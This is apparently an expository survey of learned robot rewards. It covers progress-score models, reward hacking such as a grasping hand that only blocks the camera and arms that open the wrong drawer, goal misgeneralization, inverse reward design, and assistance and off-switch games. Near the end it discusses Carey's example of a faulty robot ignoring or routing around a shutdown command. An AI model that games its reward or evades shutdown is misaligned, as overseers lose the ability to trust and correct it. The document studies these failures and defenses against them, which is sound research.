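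The comparison with SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, gave mixed results:

| Task | Test rollouts | With mistakes | Error, REMORA | Error, SARM | Rank agreement, REMORA | Rank agreement, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 196 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 120 | 25 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA beats SARM most clearly on parcels, where the test set contains only one rollout with a mistake. On bottles, where recovery matters, REMORA's error is only slightly lower, and SARM orders the moments better. Both models were trained on these tasks, so the results don't show whether a general model like Robometer would detect a dropped bottle. The benchmark also has no rollouts that end in failure.

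### Training real robots with the scores

The least demanding use of a progress score is to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should copy most closely. A bad score does limited damage here, since the robot still only copies what people did. Chen and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks and gave more weight to the movements that raised TOPReward's score. The resulting policies did better than ordinary cloning on all six tasks, with a total of about 41 out of 60 compared with 29, counting partly completed attempts.

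Reinforcement learning relies on the score much more heavily. Lee and colleagues first checked in simulation whether more accurate reward models train better policies, and found a correlation of 0.83. Then they used a real arm whose policy had already learned from demonstrations, and trained it further on two new tasks with one reward at the end of each rollout. In the human condition, a person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

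| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly helped, and the two VLMs ranked in the same order as on the benchmark. The person's reward still gave better results on both tasks. With 20 trials, its lead was five successes on the monkey task but only two on the drawer task, a gap that could easily be chance.

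Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the simplest hand-written reward, which gives credit only for success. They used two simulated tasks that a robot can eventually learn almost perfectly from the success-only reward. With a version of Robometer trained on other tasks in the same simulator, the robot needed only a quarter to a half as much experience. The comparison did not include a carefully shaped formula like the one Popov's team wrote for stacking bricks.

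On a real arm, Robometer raised an existing policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, where the reward model also determined when the second stage began, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attributed much of the difference to how poorly RoboReward accounted for the instruction. It often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the rollout as a success and reinforced the mistake.

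## Training a robot against a learned reward

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using a reward based on a person's judgements of short videos. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes how to train a robot against a learned reward. The robot starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person sees two clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program fits a reward to these choices, a policy trains on that reward, and the policy's new behaviour supplies the next clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a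 person less than an hour. A reward that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

Early in training, a hand that hid the object from view was presumably also close to it, so it made sense for evaluators to prefer clips that showed this. Training then produced many clips in which the hand hid the object without touching it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the scene from only one viewpoint. To fix this, the team drew thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

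In this case people were still watching and could correct the mistake. When a policy trains on a fixed reward model, such as one that scores progress from video, any mistake in the model remains throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

### How a small error becomes a large one

In general, a reward model's low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues put it in the title of a 2025 paper. Regret is how much less return a policy gets than the best possible policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *CRITICHACK* when they warn that a reward model can predict well and still lead to a poor policy.

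A made-up version of the grasping task shows how this can happen. Suppose someone records 1,000 attempts and fits a reward to them:

| What the hand does | Recorded attempts | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the object | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps it | 90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Hovers in front of the camera | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The average error is only (90 × 0.05 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.0145. But hovering has the highest learned reward, so the best policy under that reward hovers every time, and its return under the intended reward is 0 when it could have been 1. The learned reward has not changed since the test, but hovering was only 1% of the data and is now all the robot does.

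This happens only when the recordings contain few examples of the overrated behaviour, the robot can produce it, and training changes the policy enough to make it common. If 100 of the 1,000 recorded attempts had been hovers, an average error of 0.0145 would have allowed them an average score of at most 0.145, far below a grasp. If training could make no behaviour more than five times as common as in the recordings, the robot would hover at most 5% of the time. In general, the average error under the new policy is at most the average error on the recordings multiplied by the largest factor by which training increases the frequency of any situation. Here that factor is 100, which gives a limit of 1.45, too high to be useful.

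### Rewards that could not train a second policy

Some early evidence came from experiments that reused a learned reward to train a second policy. Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring cost function, for example, trained the second policy much less well than the first. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of failure in rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers froze each learned reward, used it to train a new policy that started from random behaviour, and scored that policy by the true reward. A simulated evaluator made the comparisons according to exactly the noisy model that the learning program assumed, so human error played no part.

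In one test, McKinney and colleagues trained the first policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. They kept the number of comparisons the same, so a longer run meant more training between rounds of comparisons. More training made the first policy better but the second one worse. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about the transition from bad running to good, which is where a new policy has to begin.

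A second test had two rooms joined by a small doorway, with reward for staying in the inner one. The first policies mostly stayed inside, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square inside. Some new policies trained on such rewards did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward.

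Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this small world, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The networks tend to make different mistakes where they lack data. If the inner room is worth 1 and five networks score an unfamiliar square outside it at 3, −1, 0.5, 0 and 0.2, a policy trained on the first network alone would learn to leave the room, but the average score is only 0.54, which is less than the room is worth. Averaging hardly affected the first policies, so a test of those policies alone would not have shown that it helped.

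McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has learned a policy rather than a reward. They caution that their environments were simple and that averaging may not work as well on larger problems. Training the first policy for longer did not noticeably increase the failures in the two-room world, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize.

### Paying for unfinished work

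A vision-language model (VLM) used as the reward commonly reports success too early. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a VLM to judge from video whether each attempt succeeded. The VLM often reported success when the arm had only picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

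Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM as it is and rewrites the instruction. It needs three successful demonstrations, or ten in their test on a real robot, with labels that mark when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration off after every frame, which turns a 100-frame video into 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second VLM reads the current instruction, along with examples of clips that the first VLM misjudged, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves this score:

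share of unfinished clips judged unfinished + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged finished

Given the original instruction for a can-moving task, the VLM recognized every finished clip but also accepted 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. Given the rewritten instruction, it recognized 68.8% of the finished clips and accepted none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007.

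The weighting penalizes false successes more than missed ones, because a false success teaches the robot to stop halfway, while a missed one only deprives it of some useful feedback. The drawback is that an instruction under which the VLM never reports success scores 1.000, almost as much as the one the program chose. Gumbsch and colleagues found that searches rarely recovered after reaching such an instruction, so they ran ten searches for each task and kept the best result.

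They then trained policies on the rewritten instructions. On four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward improved success rates by up to 40% over the other VLM rewards. Most of those, including RoboReward, achieved little. Policies trained with the simulator's own success signal reached 60% to 80% at best, and Demo2Reward came close to that on one task. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as the team's hand-written success test. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The real-robot result is an average of three training runs.

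Some of the rewritten instructions would be odd ways for a person to say what they wanted. They describe objects by appearance and list conditions to check or ignore, and one calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM identified it as red. The wording fits the VLM's perception of these scenes, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it may stop working if the lighting or camera changes.

The clips also contain only one type of failure, an unfinished task. Every demonstration eventually succeeded, so none showed a robot making the right movement on the wrong object. An instruction can therefore get a perfect score on these clips without being tested on that mistake.

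### The wrong drawer

The nut-fitting policy's failure was easy to notice because its success rate stayed at zero. Before trusting a learned reward, engineers commonly check that it scores successes higher than failures and that training on it makes the robot succeed more often. Luo and colleagues found rewards that passed both checks while the robot increasingly acted on the wrong object.

In the first task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it is already partly open. If the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*. Each attempt is classified using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model never receives.

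The arm began with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and succeeded 17.2% of the time, with 14.1% wrong-object failures. The team trained it further on Robometer's estimate, at the last frame, of the probability of success. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and the same number of attempts on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. This control matters because any training might make an arm pull harder on whatever it touches. The changes, in percentage points over 512 test scenes, were:

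| Reward | Training runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. After the team added three more runs each with Robometer and the completion measure, the gap in wrong-object failures was 8.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12.

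Liang and colleagues had already found this weakness in RoboReward, and Luo and colleagues show that Robometer shares it. They also tried Liang and colleagues' published training recipe, which ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this rule would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes. Training with the recipe again raised wrong-object failures, this time by 11.1 points.

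Most of the new failures occurred where the robot had not succeeded before training. In runs from a second starting policy, the team compared 2,560 pairs of attempts in the same scenes before and after Robometer training. Of the attempts that had previously achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

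The team then ran the policies on a physical arm and cabinet, without any training there. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The difference in successes could easily be due to chance. Someone who looked only at successes would conclude that Robometer worked about as well as the true measure.

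### What the accuracy figure hid

Before training, Robometer seemed good at telling successes from failures overall, but it was barely better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall and 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures alone.

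Both figures are correct, because the first is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, usually attempts that made little progress. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC mostly measures how well Robometer recognizes an arm that has done almost nothing. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the runs from the second starting policy. The overall AUROC there was 0.813, but Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes, and 13 of its 16 highest-scoring attempts, out of nearly 21,000, were wrong-object failures.

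Robometer responds to only part of the instruction. When the team rescored the same videos under "pick up the cup", the scores for opening either drawer fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). A test that swaps in instructions from unrelated tasks would miss this fault, so the wrong instruction has to name the same action on another object in the scene.

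### Which failures training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a model in which training raises the average reward r but pays a price for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The new policy π maximizes

the average of r under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge, and β sets its price. To find the best π, consider raising the probability of a single rollout τ by a tiny amount. The reward term changes at the rate r(τ) and the penalty at the rate β × [log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + 1]. At the optimum, the difference between these two rates must be the same for every rollout, because otherwise moving some probability from one rollout to another would help. So log(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant, and

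π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. The formula resembles the one in maximum entropy IRL, except that each rollout starts from its old probability.

The drawer figures show what this does. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With β = 1, and treating all attempts of one kind as if they had the same score:

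| Outcome | Attempts before | Mean score | exp(score) | Attempts × exp(score) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 167 | 17% | 23% |
| Wrong object | 72 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 133 | 14% | 18% |
| Other failure | 352 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 421 | 69% | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, although Robometer scores successes slightly higher. Both score above the average of 0.32. For weak training, meaning a large β, the exact rule is that an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean score is above the mean of all attempts. To make wrong-drawer failures less common, a reward therefore has to score them below the average attempt of a robot that usually fails, not just below successes.

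Stronger training doesn't quickly solve the problem. With β = 0.1, the same calculation gives 61% successes, 37% wrong-object failures and 2% other failures. Real scores also vary within each class, and as training gets stronger, the highest scores matter most. If wrong-object failures have the highest scores, they eventually displace even the successes. The team observed this in a simpler set-up where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. In one run, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on the true measure in the same set-up produced 54 successes.

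The formula describes an idealized form of training that can only make existing behaviour more or less common, whereas full training also creates new behaviour. When the team reweighted the actual scores to match the reward improvement from Robometer training, the formula predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, successes actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The formula predicted the direction of both changes correctly but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures, which are the failures that matter here.

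### Two cubes in two places

A second task tested the rule in advance. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. A decoy stack therefore tended to replace a correct stack, so the relevant comparison is between the scores for those two outcomes, not the average over all attempts.

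Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever red cube that was. From these scores, Luo and colleagues predicted the result of training in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Score of a decoy stack | Score of a correct stack | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% | 69% |
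| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 near-red, 0.17 blue | 0.67 | 18% | 0% |

As expected, decoy stacks increased only in the first arrangement. In the third arrangement, the low scores for blue decoys made the first position the better choice overall, and the policy made the same choice for both colours. In the two arrangements without the problem, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%.

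The second arrangement is the more worrying result because it shows how testing a reward in only one scene can mislead. Success rose above 80% and the robot stopped stacking the decoy, so an engineer who tried this arrangement first could reasonably have concluded that Robometer recognized the right cube. Swapping the two cubes, with no other change, made the robot stack the wrong one in most attempts.

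### A check before training and a repair

An engineer can apply the rule before training because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. The robot performs the task a few hundred times. A person or a simulator labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the reward model scores each one. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object failures more common.

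In the studies by Luo and colleagues, predicting whether wrong-object failures would grow took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was right in all nine studies where they used it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. On videos from the physical arm, where a person could do the labelling, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts. In the simpler set-up with 24 patterns, the gap between the average for wrong-object failures and the average for all attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with how much wrong-object failures grew. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that growth.

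The check requires someone to know which attempts compete with each other, which was different for the drawers and the cubes. Someone also has to think of the failure and define it. The labels didn't record whether the arm broke the handle when it opened the right drawer, so a reward that favours broken handles could pass. The check also can't test for a failure that the starting policy never produces, because there is no score to compare.

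If the check predicts a problem, gentler training only delays it. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score Robometer gave when the instruction named the upper drawer. This made the ranking worse, because naming the upper drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one.

Changing the pictures worked. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they ended up, and redraws the frames for Robometer to score. If the arm pulled the upper drawer, the new pictures show the drawer back in its original place, so the attempt looks like a failure. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

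Training on these scores raised drawer successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the completion measure. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no decoy stacks. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%. When the team redrew the pictures without moving anything back, the failures grew as before, so the difference came from the reset.

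A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an object not named in the task had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule withheld reward for nearly all the behavior that worked.

The repair removes evidence of side effects because the program puts every other object back. If an arm opened the correct drawer and knocked a cup off the cabinet, the new pictures would show the drawer open and the cup in place. The repair also needs a simulator that can restore the scene, and it would presumably confuse the reward model in a task where the robot has to move an unnamed object out of the way first.

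*CRITICHACK*, a preprint, covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and only the drawer task on a physical robot. Its scenes were chosen to contain decoys, such as a drawer that is already partly open. The results show that the usual checks can miss a serious fault in two current reward models, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks. Even with decoys present, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 settings in the simpler set-up.

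### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A robot that opens the wrong drawer may have been trained on a faulty reward, or it may have learned the wrong goal from a correct one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training reward expressed. An example of goal misgeneralization is the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres even though its reward was correct.

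An agent can also fail in a new place because it lacks the skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues (2022) with separating whether an agent can reach its target from whether the target is the right one. For example, an arm that fumbles with an unfamiliar handle has lost its skill, while one that smoothly opens the wrong drawer still has the skill but has applied it to the wrong goal.

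Scoring a bad attempt with the reward used in training usually shows whether the reward is at fault. Here it was, because Robometer gave the wrong drawer a score of 0.61, nearly as high as the score for the right one. In the control, training on the completion measure hardly made the mistake more frequent, which supports this conclusion.

The cube experiments show how the other fault could arise. Luo and colleagues also trained policies on the simulator's exact test of whether the right cube was on the block. In each of the two arrangements with only a near-red decoy, the target was always in the same position, so a policy that learned "take the cube in this position" would have earned as much reward as one that learned "take the bright red cube". Luo and colleagues tested each policy only in the arrangement it had trained in, so the results can't show which rule it learned. A policy that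 learned the position would stack the decoy if the cubes were swapped, and would correctly receive no reward.

Changing the training scenes can help with this, although correcting the reward cannot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of using varied scenes. The usual one maximizes the average return over randomly generated scenes. Suppose the cubes are swapped in one scene out of a hundred, and a correct stack is worth 1. A policy that relies on position gets 0.99 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may well produce it. The other method minimizes the largest regret in any scene. The policy that relies on position has a regret of 1 in the swapped scene, which is the worst possible, so this method rules it out however rare that scene is.

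The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In small grid worlds, policies trained on random scenes pursued the wrong goal. Existing methods that search for scenes with high regret were more resistant, although they did not always find the policy described by the theory. These methods calculate regret from the reward, so they still need a reward that is correct in the unusual scenes. With Robometer as the reward, a search for high regret could steer training toward arrangements where the robot is not yet stacking the cube that Robometer prefers.

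## Treating the reward as uncertain

An engineer who trains a robot on Robometer's score treats that score as correct, even where it is wrong. The engineer can instead keep every reward that fits the evidence and use all of them to choose the robot's behaviour. Where those rewards favour different actions, the robot can act cautiously, ask a question or let a person overrule it.

### A written reward as evidence

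*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written rewards. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target across terrain with lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her formula doesn't penalize it, and a robot that later encounters lava may drive straight through it.

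Alice's formula is good evidence of what she wants on dirt and grass. It says nothing reliable about lava, because a formula with a huge lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on a field without any. The robot therefore needs to know which environment she wrote the formula for. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

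The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. To get the probability that each candidate is the true reward, the robot multiplies the candidate's prior probability by this likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the training field has one route over dirt and one over grass, and Alice's formula sends the robot over dirt. Taking the route she prefers is worth 1, and taking the other is worth 0. With β = 2, a designer who prefers dirt writes a formula that favours dirt with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 88%, and one who prefers grass does so 12% of the time. If the robot starts from even odds, it now assigns an 88% probability to Alice preferring dirt.

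Suppose a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10, each with a prior probability of one third. The behaviour in training has the same true return in all three cases, so the likelihood is the same and each value keeps its probability of one third. Alice's formula implicitly gives lava a value of 0, but the robot does not treat this as evidence of lava's true value.

An exact calculation has to compare Alice's formula with every other formula she could have written, and solve a planning problem for each comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if it were β observed demonstrations, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

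### Planning cautiously

The robot still has to choose a route. In the new field, the short route crosses one square of lava, and a detour costs 2 in lost time:

| Value of the lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | −2 |
| Worst | −10 | −2 |

A robot that maximizes its average return across the candidate rewards takes the short route, as it would have under Alice's formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single average reward, which discards the uncertainty. When they have the robot maximize its worst return across the candidates instead, it takes the detour.

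The same rule would keep the robot away from a pot of gold if Alice had forgotten to mention gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a milder kind of caution, which lowers an action's score according to how much the reward estimates disagree. It measures disagreement among several models and several simulated human judges. The method can't detect a mistake that all the estimates share.

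Worst-case planning also depends on the reference point for the scores. Suppose an engineer measures every route relative to the short one, which then always scores 0. The detour scores 8, −2 or −12. Its worst score is now lower than the short route's, so the robot drives over the lava, although the problem is the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps usually had a route much like those in the training map. The researchers expect the right choice to vary from task to task.

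The tests used grid maps and a simulated designer. The training map had no lava, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In one version, the robot had a lava detector that the designer had never needed. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 measurements per square, none of which was a lava indicator. The cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that maximized the written reward. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robot that maximized the written reward. The cautious robot had to infer a reward over the raw measurements from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made its inference harder.

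These are small problems, and no person wrote the rewards. The candidate rewards were also all weighted sums of the measurements. If the robot measured terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum would describe what Alice wants, and the method would be unlikely to work well.

### Planning for the largest loss

Lazzati and Metelli avoid the problem of the reference point by comparing each policy with the best one available under the same reward. The robot chooses the policy π that minimizes

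the maximum, over every reward r that fits the evidence, of J*(r) − J(π, r)

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected return under r and J*(r) is the best possible. Adding a constant to every return under r cancels out.

In the lava example, the short route loses 8 compared with the detour if lava is worth −10, and the detour loses 12 compared with the short route if lava is worth 10. The short route has the smaller worst loss, so this rule sends the robot over the lava, because missing something valuable also counts as a loss. If the highest candidate value were 5, the detour's worst loss would be 7, and the robot would go around. The rule's caution therefore depends on which candidate values are included.

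If the worst loss is too large, the evidence can't support the intended use, and the engineer needs to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, and does not plan. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return between the two policies that any candidate reward allows, and reports the midpoint, which can be wrong by at most half the gap. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, errors from limited data add only a small chosen amount to this bound. The data and computing time required grow at a manageable rate if some reward satisfies all the evidence by some margin.

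To illustrate the algorithm, Rob-ReL, the paper uses a simulated road on which a person values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The true difference in value between always steering right and always steering left was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.20, with a largest possible error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set consistent with the evidence could have given an error of 1.64. The error guarantee is sound, but because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish whether the person would rather steer right or left.

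### Adding a second kind of evidence

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of evidence as a constraint and keep the rewards that satisfy all of them. The evidence can be demonstrations, comparisons, or corrections. A correction gives a constraint because someone who pushes a robot's arm onto a different path presumably prefers the new path to the old one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each can rule out something that the other can't. Suppose the stiff door opens on 80% of pushes and leaving it alone is worth 0. A noisy demonstrator's choices reveal only the average value of a push, say 0.8. That average fits a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it also fits 0 for success and 4 for failure. Suppose the person also compares recordings without error. They prefer the opened door to leaving it alone,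 and they are indifferent between a failed push and leaving it alone. These comparisons fix the value of a failed push at 0 but allow any positive value for success. Combining them with the average of 0.8 fixes the value of success at 1.

Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of evidence from the same environment leave similar ambiguity. Evidence from a second environment is therefore often more useful. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then uses the likelihood from inverse reward design to combine them into one set of probabilities over possible rewards. Alice could write one formula for a lawn and another for a field with lava, instead of finding one that works in both. The method then plans with the average reward, which works best when the separate formulas together cover everything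 important.

The calculation assumes that each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment. If Alice makes the same mistake every time, the robot counts each repetition as independent evidence. Combining sources also combines their behavioural models. If one model is wrong, its constraint may exclude the true reward, and further evidence cannot restore it.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

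In the methods above, a person provides evidence and the robot then acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, makes learning and acting parts of one problem. Researchers now usually call this problem an *assistance game*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) defines an assistance game as a set of situations, actions for a person and a robot, the physics, a discount factor, a set of possible goals and a reward that depends on the goal. The person knows the goal, while the robot starts with probabilities over the possible goals and updates them as it watches the person. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the person does.

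The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a proof that acting as one would alone, the behavior assumed in ordinary IRL, is not optimal for a demonstrator in an assistance game. For example, a person who normally carries coffee 20 cm from a laptop might keep the cup much farther away while the robot is watching.

Solving the game is hard because the robot has to plan for what it might learn as well as for what might happen. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the amount of computation by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. More recently, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system called AssistanceZero helped with building in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

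Russell and his colleagues also argue that a robot uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. In their model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot can act, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or let a person decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 70% chance of being worth 3 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −5. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. If the person knows which case holds and chooses correctly, letting them decide is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person will use it only to prevent the bad outcome.

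### When the truth is not among the candidates

A robot that assigns zero probability to the bad outcome expects no benefit from being switched off. Carey (2017) bases his objection on this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The robot is uncertain which of the two cases it is in, but it calculates that the risky action is better in both, so nothing the person says can change its choice. This −50 outcome happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever they do.

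Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey then wires the robot to obey the command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can go around the area where the command works, it does so, because it expects a small chance that the person will shut it down by mistake.

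Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown also creates problems. A large reward makes even a properly working robot shut down. A reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

The earlier theorems on deference do not cover these cases because they assume the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey thinks a safety device should not require this, since its purpose is to work when other things have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and overrides the rest of the system, and he recommends designing the robot so that it has no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a system could be described within the framework of assistance games, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

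A less extreme error can also make a robot impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives that shape only a 20% chance. When the person puts a block at the side, an ordinary IRL robot assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time. Its estimate that the person wants both at the side rises to only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting a block on top would not have helped the person either, because the shape they want has no block there.

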